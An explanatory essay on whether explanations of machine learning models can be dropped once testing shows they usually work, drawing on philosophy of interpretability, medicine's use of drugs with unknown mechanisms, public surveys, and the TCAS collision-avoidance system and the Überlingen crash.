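# Can Explanations Be Dropped Once an AI Model Is Known to Work Most of the Time?

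## The argument that explanations are needed only until a model is proven

Machine learning is a way of building software by deriving its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. The resulting program is called a model. Many of the most accurate models are so large that nobody can follow how they get from an input to an output. Engineers can list every calculation, but there are far too many, and few mean anything to a reader on their own. Researchers, philosophers and regulators disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that people need explanations of a model only until testing and early use have shown how often and how badly it fails, and that its record is enough from then on. Others think people need explanations for as long as the model is in use, at least where a mistake can hurt somebody.

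Post offices sort letters with a machine that uses a model to read handwritten postal codes. The sender doesn't know why the model read a particular scrawl as a 7, and probably doesn't care. The post office knows from long use roughly how many letters the machine misroutes, and those letters usually just arrive late. It is much less obvious that a good record makes explanations unnecessary for a model that refuses loans or looks for tumours in scans.

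### Terms

An *explanation* is an account of why a model gave a particular output, or of how it produces outputs in general. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls the first kind local and the second global. A local explanation might cover why the model read one scrawl as a 7, and a global one might cover which strokes it relies on across all envelopes. *Explainability* means that someone can give such an account of a model or a decision. A decision can be explainable even if a model used in making it is not. For example, a bank officer may be able to explain refusing a loan even though nobody can explain the model the officer consulted.

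*Interpretability* is how well people can understand a model's workings, either because the model is simple, like a short list of yes-or-no questions, or because researchers have studied its internals. *Transparency* is openness about a system's purpose, training data, test results, logs and incidents. A company can be entirely transparent about a model that nobody can explain. An *opaque model*, or black box, is one whose outputs people can observe without being able to follow the reasons for them. Usage varies a good deal. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that authors gave "diverse and occasionally discordant" reasons for wanting interpretability. Lipton and several philosophers also use "transparency" to mean understanding a model's mechanism.

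Many of the explanations companies sell are *post hoc*, meaning that a separate method produces them after the fact, and they may not match what the model did. LIME, a widely used post hoc method, fits a small readable model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single prediction. In an example from the philosopher Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026), an opaque model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting for the prediction and the lack of fatigue as counting against it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for such decisions in the first place. If Rudin is right, dropping explanations could mean giving up a model simple enough to check by hand, which is a greater loss than giving up a post hoc account that never matched the model. An organisation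 that has built its procedures around an opaque model also cannot easily switch back to an interpretable one.

The explanation needed also depends on who is asking. To fix the sorting machine, its developer needs to know why it confuses 1 and 7. The post office that operates it needs to know which envelopes to send to a human sorter. Someone whose court summons went to the wrong town wants to know what happened to that letter and who is responsible. "Dropping" explanations can therefore mean that developers stop studying the model, that the product stops showing reasons next to its outputs, that the operator stops answering people who ask about their own case, or that a regulator approves models that cannot be explained. A person could accept some of these and reject others.

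### The argument in steps

Put as carefully as its supporters would probably want it, the argument runs:

1. The purpose of explaining a model is to find out how it may fail.
2. Testing, followed by a period of supervised use, establishes the model's *risk profile*: how often it fails, how badly, and in which conditions.
3. Once people know the risk profile, explanations add little information, and they have costs: accuracy given up for a simpler model, the effort of producing and reading them, and false reassurance from a plausible account that is wrong.
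4. So people may drop the explanations and rely on the *track record*, which is the model's measured results in tests and in use.

Under this argument, explanations still have a role during development, when nobody yet knows how the model behaves, and the argument does not justify deploying an untested model. If the only goal is to avoid failures, the conclusion follows from the premises, so any disagreement must be about the premises.

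The claim that interpretability reduces accuracy is disputed. Even in a 2018 talk titled *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana accepts that the most accurate models are usually the hardest to understand. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, cites several empirical studies that looked for a clear inverse relation between the two and did not find one. If a readable model predicts as well as an opaque one on some task, accuracy is no reason to prefer the opaque one for that task.

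### Who has defended it, and how far

Doshi-Velez and Kim give the best-known version of the exemption. They write that explanation is unnecessary where unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or where the problem is "sufficiently well-studied and validated in real applications" that people trust the system even though it is imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. The second condition requires the problem itself to be well studied, so a new model with excellent test scores on a badly understood problem would not meet it.

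Outside the exemption, Doshi-Velez and Kim say people need explanations when they cannot fully write down what they want from the system, so that no score can capture it. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but incompleteness leaves a bias of unknown size. In safety, nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. In ethics, a lender may want a "fair" model but be unable to reduce fairness to a formula, or may protect the groups it thought of and miss others. Objectives can also be mismatched, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep taking the pills.

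In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) accept the general reasoning but object that the list of exempt systems doesn't account for who receives the explanations. Most people have no interest in how a sorting machine works, but its developers still need explanations to debug it and find security holes. They think somebody nearly always needs an explanation, which makes it hard to defend exempting a whole system.

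Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further than Doshi-Velez and Kim. Shen's starting point is that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that heart patients check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually stop. To trust a model, on this account, is to expect it to fulfil a contract, which consists of a range of cases, a set of measurable tasks and a standard for success. The model's trustworthiness is then a conditional probability,

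P(the model fulfils the contract | *B*),

where *B* is all the evidence about its behaviour. If testers have plenty of cases from the conditions of use, they can estimate this directly. If they don't, they have to infer it from other evidence. Shen concludes that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run the model at will and watch what it does is both.

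Shen concedes that interpretability helps when people have not fully specified the contract, which is the situation Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness. Doshi-Velez and Kim would ask for explanations to expose the gaps, while Shen would work harder on stating the requirements in measurable terms. Shen's approach seems reasonable for a pacemaker. It is harder to see how that work would ever be finished for fairness in lending, since, as Shen notes, people define fairness in dozens of ways and some of them contradict each other.

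LeCun and Caruana debated this publicly in December 2017 at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The conference's entry for the panel, NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), lists it as part of a symposium on interpretable machine learning. LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, argued that machine learning does not need interpretability. According to people who followed the debate, he preferred good prediction to good interpretability, held that testing is what counts in the end, and compared models to medicines, which go through staged trials and may work for reasons nobody knows. Caruana replied that some faults in the testing can be found only when people can read the model, and cited a pneumonia model that had rated asthma patients as low risk. LeCun granted that one has to test carefully. Both wanted testing, and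 they disagreed on the fairly narrow question of whether testers who cannot see what a model has learned will know what to test for.

Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, come close to the staged argument. They argue that explanation methods benefit developers, by helping them see what a model has picked up, but that end users are better served by rigorous validation and enough transparency for outsiders to repeat it. They also describe several ways in which explanations do harm. Different post hoc methods disagree about which features mattered, and even about whether a feature raised or lowered the score, and developers tend to settle the matter by picking a favourite method. A company can choose a method that happens not to reveal a bias. On some projects at Arca Blanca, the consultancy where Rozario and Čevora work,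 clients preferred the explanation to the model because it was simpler and agreed with what they already believed, although it was considerably less accurate. These project examples are anecdotes, but they illustrate what "false reassurance" can mean. However, Rozario and Čevora also think explanations are useful after release, for monitoring, which continues for as long as the model is in service.

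### What counts as reliable

In philosophy, reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Durán applies this view to algorithms and calls it *computational reliabilism*. On his account, a person is justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable system, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time.

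Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this argument to medicine. They also argue against relying on post hoc explanations. Suppose a second program shows a doctor which features of a mole led an opaque model to report skin cancer. The doctor has an attractive picture but no reason to believe it reflects what the model did, unless somebody can vouch for the second program, which may be just as opaque and so raise the same problem.

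Durán requires much more than good accuracy figures before explanations can be dropped. One example is a model that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 to sort ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 photographs and reported about 95% accuracy. When they shuffled the labels at random and retrained the model, accuracy fell to 48%, so the model had evidently found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still counts it as unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing known about either supports reading it from a face.

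Before calling a system reliable, Durán wants evidence about its technical performance, whether its built-in concepts fit current knowledge in the relevant science, and whether other researchers have tested, debated and replicated its results. In a preprint of *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) adds that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but a propensity, meaning that the system would usually be right across an appropriate range of cases if they came up. A system may also be reliable in some places but not others. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatment, which had success in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs matched local clinicians' best diagnoses in South Korea and Denmark.

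The face example gives the staged argument some support, because rejecting that model took no explanation of how it worked. People only needed to know that its sole input was a photograph, and disclosing that is a matter of transparency. But the example also shows that a 95% score, by itself, was very little evidence that the model worked.

Durán and Jongsma argue that reliable results justify a doctor in believing a diagnosis, but that this is "necessary but not sufficient" to justify acting on it, since the treatment also has to suit what the patient wants. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Vallor, Wu and colleagues (2020) observe that people generally already treat machine learning as reliabilists would, without saying so, and they distinguish reliabilist justification from moral justification.

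*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) makes a different argument against demanding interpretability. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, which they could also get by other means. The paper considers three such goals. People who want justification for believing an output can get it from the reliability of the process that produced it. People who want to prevent discrimination can compare the model's outcomes across groups without looking inside it. People who must reconcile their own judgement with a model's conflicting output need to know only which features the model used.

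Krishnan also doubts that an account of a model's internals would justify its output. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes the comparison to asking a person for the reasons behind an answer and being told how their neurons fired. The reply about discrimination is strong where an auditor has the outcomes and knows which groups to compare. The reply about reconciliation is the weakest. Buijsman points out that, in experiments, showing people which features had mattered to a model improved their decisions little or not at all. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept.

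### Outcomes and procedures

Buijsman sorts the dispute by what people think makes a decision acceptable. In *outcome-based* arguments, a procedure is justified if it leads to the right result often enough. The usual example is a criminal trial, which would be just because it mostly convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. Buijsman puts Durán and Jongsma, Krishnan, and the bioethicist Alex John London in this group. London argues that putting explainability ahead of accuracy can harm patients. In *procedural* arguments, people have a claim on how others decide about them, even if the result would have been the same. Kate Vredenburgh bases this claim on a right to informed self-advocacy, which covers planning one's life around the rules and challenging mistakes afterwards. Others base it on autonomy, respect for patients, or the legitimacy of power in a democracy.

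Buijsman's own contribution is to argue for explanations on outcome-based grounds, so the two camps are not simply talking about different things. In high-stakes work, a person usually decides what to do with the model's output. That person may ignore a good model or follow it too readily, as recruiters did in one experiment, so the accuracy of the decisions can differ from the model's. People also need to find and correct mistakes, and it is difficult to contest reasoning that nobody can state. Publishing a system's goals, error rates and known biases helps people challenge the system as a whole, but gives little help to someone disputing a single decision.

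Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these difficulties, the outcome-based objection to it disappears. And since present methods cannot properly explain the most complex models, strictly requiring explanations would keep those models out of high-risk uses altogether. Buijsman therefore applies the requirement to the decision instead of the model. People may use opaque models in supporting roles, provided that a human makes the decision and can give reasons for it that do not refer to the model's output.

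### What "most of the time" leaves open

Both the staged argument and reliabilism lean on the idea of a model that works most of the time. Suppose a model handles 100,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 0.1%. The errors may be spread evenly, so that every kind of case carries a risk of one in a thousand. Or the model may be perfect on 99% of cases and wrong one time in ten on the remaining 1%. The overall rate is identical:

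0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001.

Anyone whose case belongs to that 1% faces a hundred times the advertised risk.

Ordinary testing will not distinguish between these possibilities. In either case, testers should expect one error in 1,000 cases drawn at random, with about a 37% chance of seeing none. Testers who already suspect a particular kind of case can collect 100 examples of it. They would then see around ten errors if the suspicion is right, and most likely none if the errors are evenly spread. More testing can therefore settle the question without any explanation, but only if someone has an idea of where to look. That idea can come from a general explanation of how the model works, or from complaints, error logs or knowledge of the field. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Once this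 had happened, the cause was easy to guess from the outputs alone, but it would have been hard to think of testing with a low moon beforehand.

Whether human supervision is worthwhile also depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Lipton points out that people may care not only how often a model is right but also "for which examples it is right". Handing control to a model causes no extra errors if it fails only on cases that people also get wrong. But if it fails on cases that people find easy, a human check is worth keeping even when the overall error rate is tiny.

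The mix of cases can also change. If the troublesome kind grows from 1% of cases to 20%, the overall error rate rises from 0.1% to 2%, even though the model is the same. If errors were spread evenly across all cases, the rate would stay at 0.1%. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases developers used to train and test a model and the cases it handles in use.

Critics can resist the argument in three ways. First, they can argue that people need explanations not only to see how a model may fail, but also to repair it, check a single output or contest a decision. Second, they can deny that a record establishes the risk profile, because a *rare failure*, an error too infrequent to show in average accuracy or in a test of ordinary size, may be the one that matters most. Third, they can accept that the profile was correct on the day of approval but deny that it stays valid once the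 cases, the users or the model itself have changed. Supporters can try to answer the second and third objections with better tests and continued monitoring, without bringing explanations back. But testing and monitoring cannot replace explanations that serve purposes other than predicting failures, such as telling a borrower why a loan was refused.

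## Medicines prescribed before anyone knew how they worked

Supporters of dropping explanations most often point to medicine. A chemist at Bayer made a pure form of aspirin in 1897, and doctors gave it for pain and fever for about seventy years before anyone could say how it worked. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who uses "intellectual debt" to mean taking answers now and leaving explanations for later, dates the explanation to 1995, so the length of the gap depends on how much detail one wants. Psychiatrists have used lithium to steady the moods of people with bipolar disorder since the middle of the twentieth century, and they still don't agree on why it helps. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023)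 collects more examples, including penicillin, paracetamol and electroconvulsive therapy.

The argument is that if doctors can responsibly prescribe a drug because trials show it works, they can responsibly use an opaque model that has passed equally good trials. LeCun made the same comparison in the 2017 debate.

### London's argument

Alex John London gave the comparison its fullest defence in 2019. He begins with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say which loads a bridge must bear and why one design will hold where another won't, so other people can judge the decision and hold the engineer responsible for avoidable mistakes. London thinks that standard is reasonable for bridges, because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter, but that medicine is different. Aristotle noticed that healers with experience and no theory often did better than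 people who knew only the theory.

London then argues that medical theories are a poor guide to what works. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last large trials fail there. Some theories have done real damage:

- Surgeons long treated breast cancer by radical mastectomy, removing the breast, chest muscles and lymph nodes, because they reasoned that taking more tissue would leave less cancer to return. An American trial of 1,665 women, begun in 1971, found no significant survival advantage over less extensive surgery after 25 years.
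- Oncologists gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, then restored their bone marrow with a transplant of their own cells. The idea was that a higher dose would kill more of the tumour. In a trial published in 2000, 32% of the transplant group were alive after three years, against 38% of those on ordinary chemotherapy.
- Researchers expected beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped a trial of about 18,000 people early in 1996, when those taking the supplements had 28% more lung cancer and 17% more deaths.

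Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too. Patients differ from the people in trials, so a doctor adjusts for age, other illnesses and many other factors, drawing on experience that is hard to put into words. An equally qualified colleague might adjust differently. London argues that replacing an opaque model with a doctor may just replace one black box with another, and that the model is easier to test.

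The last step is that explaining a model may not reveal causes, because machine learning finds associations, which need not be causal. One model treated a negative cocaine test as a sign that a patient was more likely to return to hospital, but knowing this doesn't tell anyone how to prevent those returns. London worries that making a model readable may even lead people to treat its associations as causes. He reads the pneumonia model's low risk scores for asthma patients as accurate predictions that would mislead only if used for the wrong decision. He concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect benefits that make up for the lost accuracy.

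In exchange for giving up explanations, London asks for more than a model that works most of the time. Developers should test the model on several sets of data that reflect the variety of real clinics, and look for the conditions in which it fails. Hospitals should use it only for the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate. Before routine use, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and measure results that matter to patients. Auditing should continue afterwards, because clinical practice changes.

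The failed treatments, however, support a weaker conclusion than London's. They show that a plausible theory is no substitute for a trial, but not that understanding is useless once a trial has succeeded, and the staged argument depends on the latter claim.

### What regulators keep doing after approval

Regulators continue to oversee a drug after a successful trial. They approve it for stated conditions and doses. Manufacturers must pass on reports of serious side effects, and regulators can add warnings, narrow the approved uses or take the drug off the market.

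Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in trials, the chance that none of them is affected is

(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.74.

It would take about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is a harder case. Like aspirin, it reduces prostaglandin production, but its designers meant it to be gentler on the stomach. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999. About 5,000 people had taken it in studies before approval, with no sign of extra heart attacks.

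In 2000, researchers published VIGOR, a trial that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Over a median of nine months, the rofecoxib group had fewer than half as many serious stomach problems as the naproxen group, but 0.4% had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. Because nobody in the trial took a placebo, researchers couldn't tell from these results whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them.

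Each reading had a plausible mechanism. Merck favoured the second, since naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But Garret FitzGerald's group at the University of Pennsylvania had already suggested in 1999 that drugs like rofecoxib might suppress a substance that protects against clots but not another that promotes them.

A placebo-controlled trial settled the matter, though it was designed mainly to test whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps. Among 2,586 participants, 46 taking the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 taking the placebo. The yearly rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patients, or about seven extra events for every 1,000 people treated for a year. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it.

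Seven in 1,000 is not especially rare, but the harm was hard to notice because older people have heart attacks anyway, and a doctor has little reason to report one as a side effect. Reporting schemes are much better at detecting unusual events than an increase in common ones, and this would probably also apply to reports of a model's mistakes.

London could fairly cite this case as support, since only a trial could tell the right mechanism from the wrong one. But FitzGerald's account had given researchers a reason to study the heart five years before the withdrawal. Understanding was most useful here for deciding what to test next, after the drug already had a good record.

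### What knowing the mechanism adds

Evidence-based medicine, the dominant approach in clinical research, ranks randomised trials at or near the top of its hierarchy of evidence and gives little weight to laboratory evidence about mechanisms. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) explains that the approach values such evidence mainly for interpreting clinical findings, or where no clinical evidence exists. Some philosophers think evidence about mechanisms deserves more weight. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a cause in medicine normally requires both evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence that some mechanism links the two. On a moderate reading, lithium can meet this requirement, because there can be good evidence that a mechanism exists even when its details are unknown.

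Mechanisms matter most when doctors have to decide whether a trial's result applies to someone unlike the people in it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright points out that a trial shows a treatment worked somewhere, with the helping factors present there. To expect it to work elsewhere, we need a reason to think those factors are present there too. Daniel Steel describes how knowing a mechanism can supply that reason. For example, aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds, causes liver cancer in rats but hardly at all in mice. Tumour counts in the two species don't show which is the better guide to humans. Researchers compared how rats, mice and humans break the poison down, concentrating on the steps where they differ, and found that humans are more like rats in the relevant respects.

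Knowing how treatments work also helps predict how they will interact. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the risk of intellectual debt with a drug that works for unknown reasons and may be dangerous in combination with another. They expect the same problem when several AI systems interact, for instance when one diagnoses patients and another decides who gets a scarce treatment.

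Lithium is less mysterious than the analogy suggests. Doctors don't know why it steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys clear it from the body and handle it much as they handle sodium. They can therefore predict that dehydration, some blood pressure pills, and painkillers such as ibuprofen may raise it to poisonous levels, and they check patients' blood regularly. The nearest equivalent for a model would be a partial general explanation. Its users might know which inputs it relies on and what could distort them, without knowing how it combines them.

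Mechanistic explanations can also mislead after a drug is approved. According to a BMJ blog post, the heart drug amiodarone can make the thyroid either overactive or underactive, partly because it has several competing effects. The post advises explaining newly noticed side effects by mechanisms that researchers have already demonstrated, because one invented to fit the case "may deceive".

### A fixed molecule and software that changes

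A tablet of aspirin contains the same molecule wherever someone takes it, and human bodies are broadly alike. Grote argues that results from drug trials therefore often carry over to ordinary practice, provided the participants were representative, although philosophers dispute how far. Trial results for an AI model carry over less reliably, because a different camera, population or way of labelling data can make the model perform worse, even at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it could not grade. An explanation of the model would not have fixed this problem. Testing the system in clinical use, as London recommends, revealed it, but the test had to take place at that hospital.

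Developers also update software. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, defends using at least lower-risk opaque models if they are rigorously tested and reviewed by public bodies, but acknowledges that tools that keep learning in use can change unpredictably. Even after a planned update, the old version's record may not fully apply to the new one. If an update raises accuracy from 95% to 96%, it may have corrected three errors in every 100 cases and introduced two new ones. The higher average doesn't show that patients in those two cases are worse off.

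When another company copies an approved drug, regulators usually do not ask it to repeat the large trials. It has to show that its version contains the same active ingredient and delivers about the same amount into the blood at about the same rate. That is enough because pharmacologists know which properties of a tablet matter to its effect. Nobody has a comparably short list of properties to check after an update to a large opaque model, so testers have to measure its behaviour again. The analogy with drugs works best for a model that its developer no longer updates and that is used on patients and equipment like those in its trial.

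### What doctors owe patients, and what helps them

The philosopher Berman Chan argues that doctors owe patients reasons as well as reliable results. A patient may refuse to believe a frightening diagnosis, and a doctor who can explain it has a better chance of persuading them to accept treatment. A patient choosing between treatments needs to know why these are the options. A patient enduring side effects is more likely to continue if the doctor can say why the treatment is worth it. Chan allows opaque models when a doctor can confirm the output independently, as a writer checks a spellchecker's suggestion, or when a patient's condition is so desperate that there is little to lose.

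Chan denies that lithium is a counterexample. A doctor who prescribes it can look up how often it worked in trials and whether the participants resembled this patient, and can say what would change the decision. For example, the doctor might not prescribe it to someone much older than anyone in the trials. When an opaque model recommends a treatment, the doctor doesn't know which facts about the patient affected the recommendation. Trials of the treatment may not help either, since the model may have proposed it for a condition nobody has tested it on.

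This is a good objection to a model that invents treatment plans, but a weaker one to a model that reads scans, because a doctor can look up that model's error rate in similar patients, much as they would look up lithium's success rate. And much of what Chan's patients want to know is about their illness and the available treatments, which a doctor can often explain without explaining the model. Grote doubts that explaining a model's output is the best way to help patients make informed decisions, and would have them learn from clinicians or consent forms how the model works in general terms.

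Hatherley and colleagues object on London's own ground, the health of patients. Like Buijsman, they point out that people may ignore a good model, and they add that this is more likely when the model seems opaque. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80% of cases. An opaque model is right in 95%, but they follow it only half the time. A readable model is right in 90%, and they follow it nine times in ten. If their decision to follow a model has nothing to do with whether it is right, the final decisions are correct at these rates:

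- with the opaque model: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 87.5%
- with the readable model: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 89%

Although the less accurate model leads to better care in this invented example, it would not with different numbers, and Hatherley and colleagues say only that less accurate models may do so in some cases. They also report that some pathologists were content with a fairly inaccurate system if it only pointed out suspicious areas for them to examine. Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban opaque models, and think the risks may eventually fall far enough to justify using them.

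London recommends trials that measure patients' health instead of the model's accuracy, and their results would include the cases in which doctors ignored the model. So the objection applies to choosing models by their accuracy scores, and much less to London's full set of conditions.

### What the public prefers

Patients have their own views about this exchange. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England, who spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing four scenarios. In each scenario they chose between three systems. One explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, one matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, and one beat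 the expert and explained nothing. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Scenario | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplantation | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors talked about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came out. In recruitment, they doubted that there was a single best candidate to identify accurately, and they wanted feedback that would help applicants do better next time. In criminal justice, they wanted offenders to understand the decision, and many doubted that software could judge such things at all.

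The organisers set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, so the levels don't describe real products. The witnesses may also have biased the result. Witnesses in the medical scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney, but those in the other scenarios were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters, rather than people subject to the decisions.

Nussberger and colleagues found a similar pattern in seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain. People rated explanations as more than moderately important even for a model that was 90% accurate. When they had to trade explanations off against accuracy, they leaned towards accuracy, slightly more so when the stakes were high. The wording may have nudged them that way, since the instructions defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes.

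Other surveys, however, suggest that patients value explanations. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a 2026 review, describes a survey of dermatology patients in which explainability carried 26.6% of the weight in their choices and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. But these weights depend on the options offered, and accuracy will seem less important if every option is fairly accurate. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries and found that they preferred explainable systems and wanted doctors to lead the decisions. It was a convenience sample, so it may not represent patients in those countries.

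*Position* (2026), a paper calling for AI that reasons more like people, reports a survey in which participants had to assume that all the systems were equally accurate. Most preferred a system with human-like reasoning to allocate medical resources. This is compatible with the jurors' votes on kidneys, because people can want reasons when having them doesn't reduce accuracy and still give them up for a better chance of a successful transplant.

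Patients may also accept other assurances. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary visits in which a model diagnosed a rash. Respondents were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the model performed better than a specialist than if it performed worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points and FDA approval 11.1. The researchers did not include explanations as an option, so the survey can't show whether patients would accept these assurances instead. They also told respondents how well each model performed, as the organisers of the juries had done, so none of these results shows how people would choose if they doubted the accuracy figures.

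## Aircraft collision avoidance systems

Of the three systems that Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt from explanation, only aircraft collision avoidance can contribute to hundreds of deaths when it fails, so its exemption must depend entirely on how well people have studied and validated it.

Today's airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and TCAS is the last resort if they fail. The United States has required it on larger airliners since 1993, and Europe since 2000.

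### From distance to an instruction

About once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, whose equipment replies with their altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and successive distances give the closing speed. TCAS then estimates how long the pilots have left:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed.

At normal cruising altitudes, the system warns the pilots of traffic when this time falls to 48 seconds and issues an instruction at 35 seconds, provided the aircraft are also close in altitude or soon will be. Two aircraft that converge very slowly could get dangerously close while the estimated time was still long, so the system also issues an instruction when they come within a minimum distance of each other.

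To choose between climbing and descending, TCAS projects the other aircraft's path to the point of closest approach. It then works out where its own aircraft would be if the pilot waited five seconds and then climbed or descended at 1,500 feet per minute. It generally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so. The US Federal Aviation Administration puts the intended separation at 300 to 700 feet or more, depending on altitude. If both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers exchange messages so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

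### Why pilots obey without asking

Pilots hear "climb, climb" from the collision avoidance system (TCAS) and see which vertical speeds to fly, but they get no reasons. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), defends this arrangement. Checking with the controller or other instruments first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision, and a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". Manoeuvring against the instruction is especially dangerous because the other crew has probably received the opposite one. Pilots may still refuse if obeying would endanger the aircraft.

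Doshi-Velez and Kim say that the systems they exempt from explanation compute their outputs without human intervention. TCAS does calculate its instructions this way, but they prevent a collision only if a pilot acts on them. Pilots therefore learn in training how TCAS works, when it issues instructions and what its limits are. This gives them a general explanation beforehand, but they get no local explanation of the specific instruction during an emergency.

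The engineers who maintain TCAS still have both kinds of explanation. People wrote its rules, and a technical standard sets them out in full. Given the recorded inputs, an engineer can trace any instruction back to the distances, speeds and thresholds that produced it. TCAS is therefore a good example of a user not needing an explanation, but it doesn't show that a good record makes explanations of an opaque model unnecessary for everyone.

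### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A lone controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled his direct phone lines and a visual warning of conflicts. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. A pilot in the Tupolev pointed out the instruction to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people.

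Investigators needed a detailed local explanation of what TCAS had done. Impact and fire had destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but each computer stores data about the other aircraft. The BFU team recovered the Tupolev's memory chip and, with the manufacturer's help, read it out bit by bit.

The stored figures show how traceable the logic is. In the 24 seconds before the instructions, the distance fell from 11.97 to 7.11 nautical miles, or about 0.2 nautical miles a second. At that rate the aircraft would have met in

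7.11 ÷ 0.2025 ≈ 35 seconds,

which is the threshold for that altitude. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so sending it down avoided a crossing. Specialists at Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, simulated the encounter and confirmed that TCAS had worked as designed. Both aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed.

It was less obvious why TCAS had not reversed its instructions once the Tupolev was going the wrong way. Its rules allowed a reversal only if several conditions held, including that the aircraft had already moved more than 100 feet apart in altitude in the new direction. The designers had included these conditions because frequent reversals would have undermined pilots' trust. But at Überlingen the two aircraft descended almost together, so the conditions were never met.

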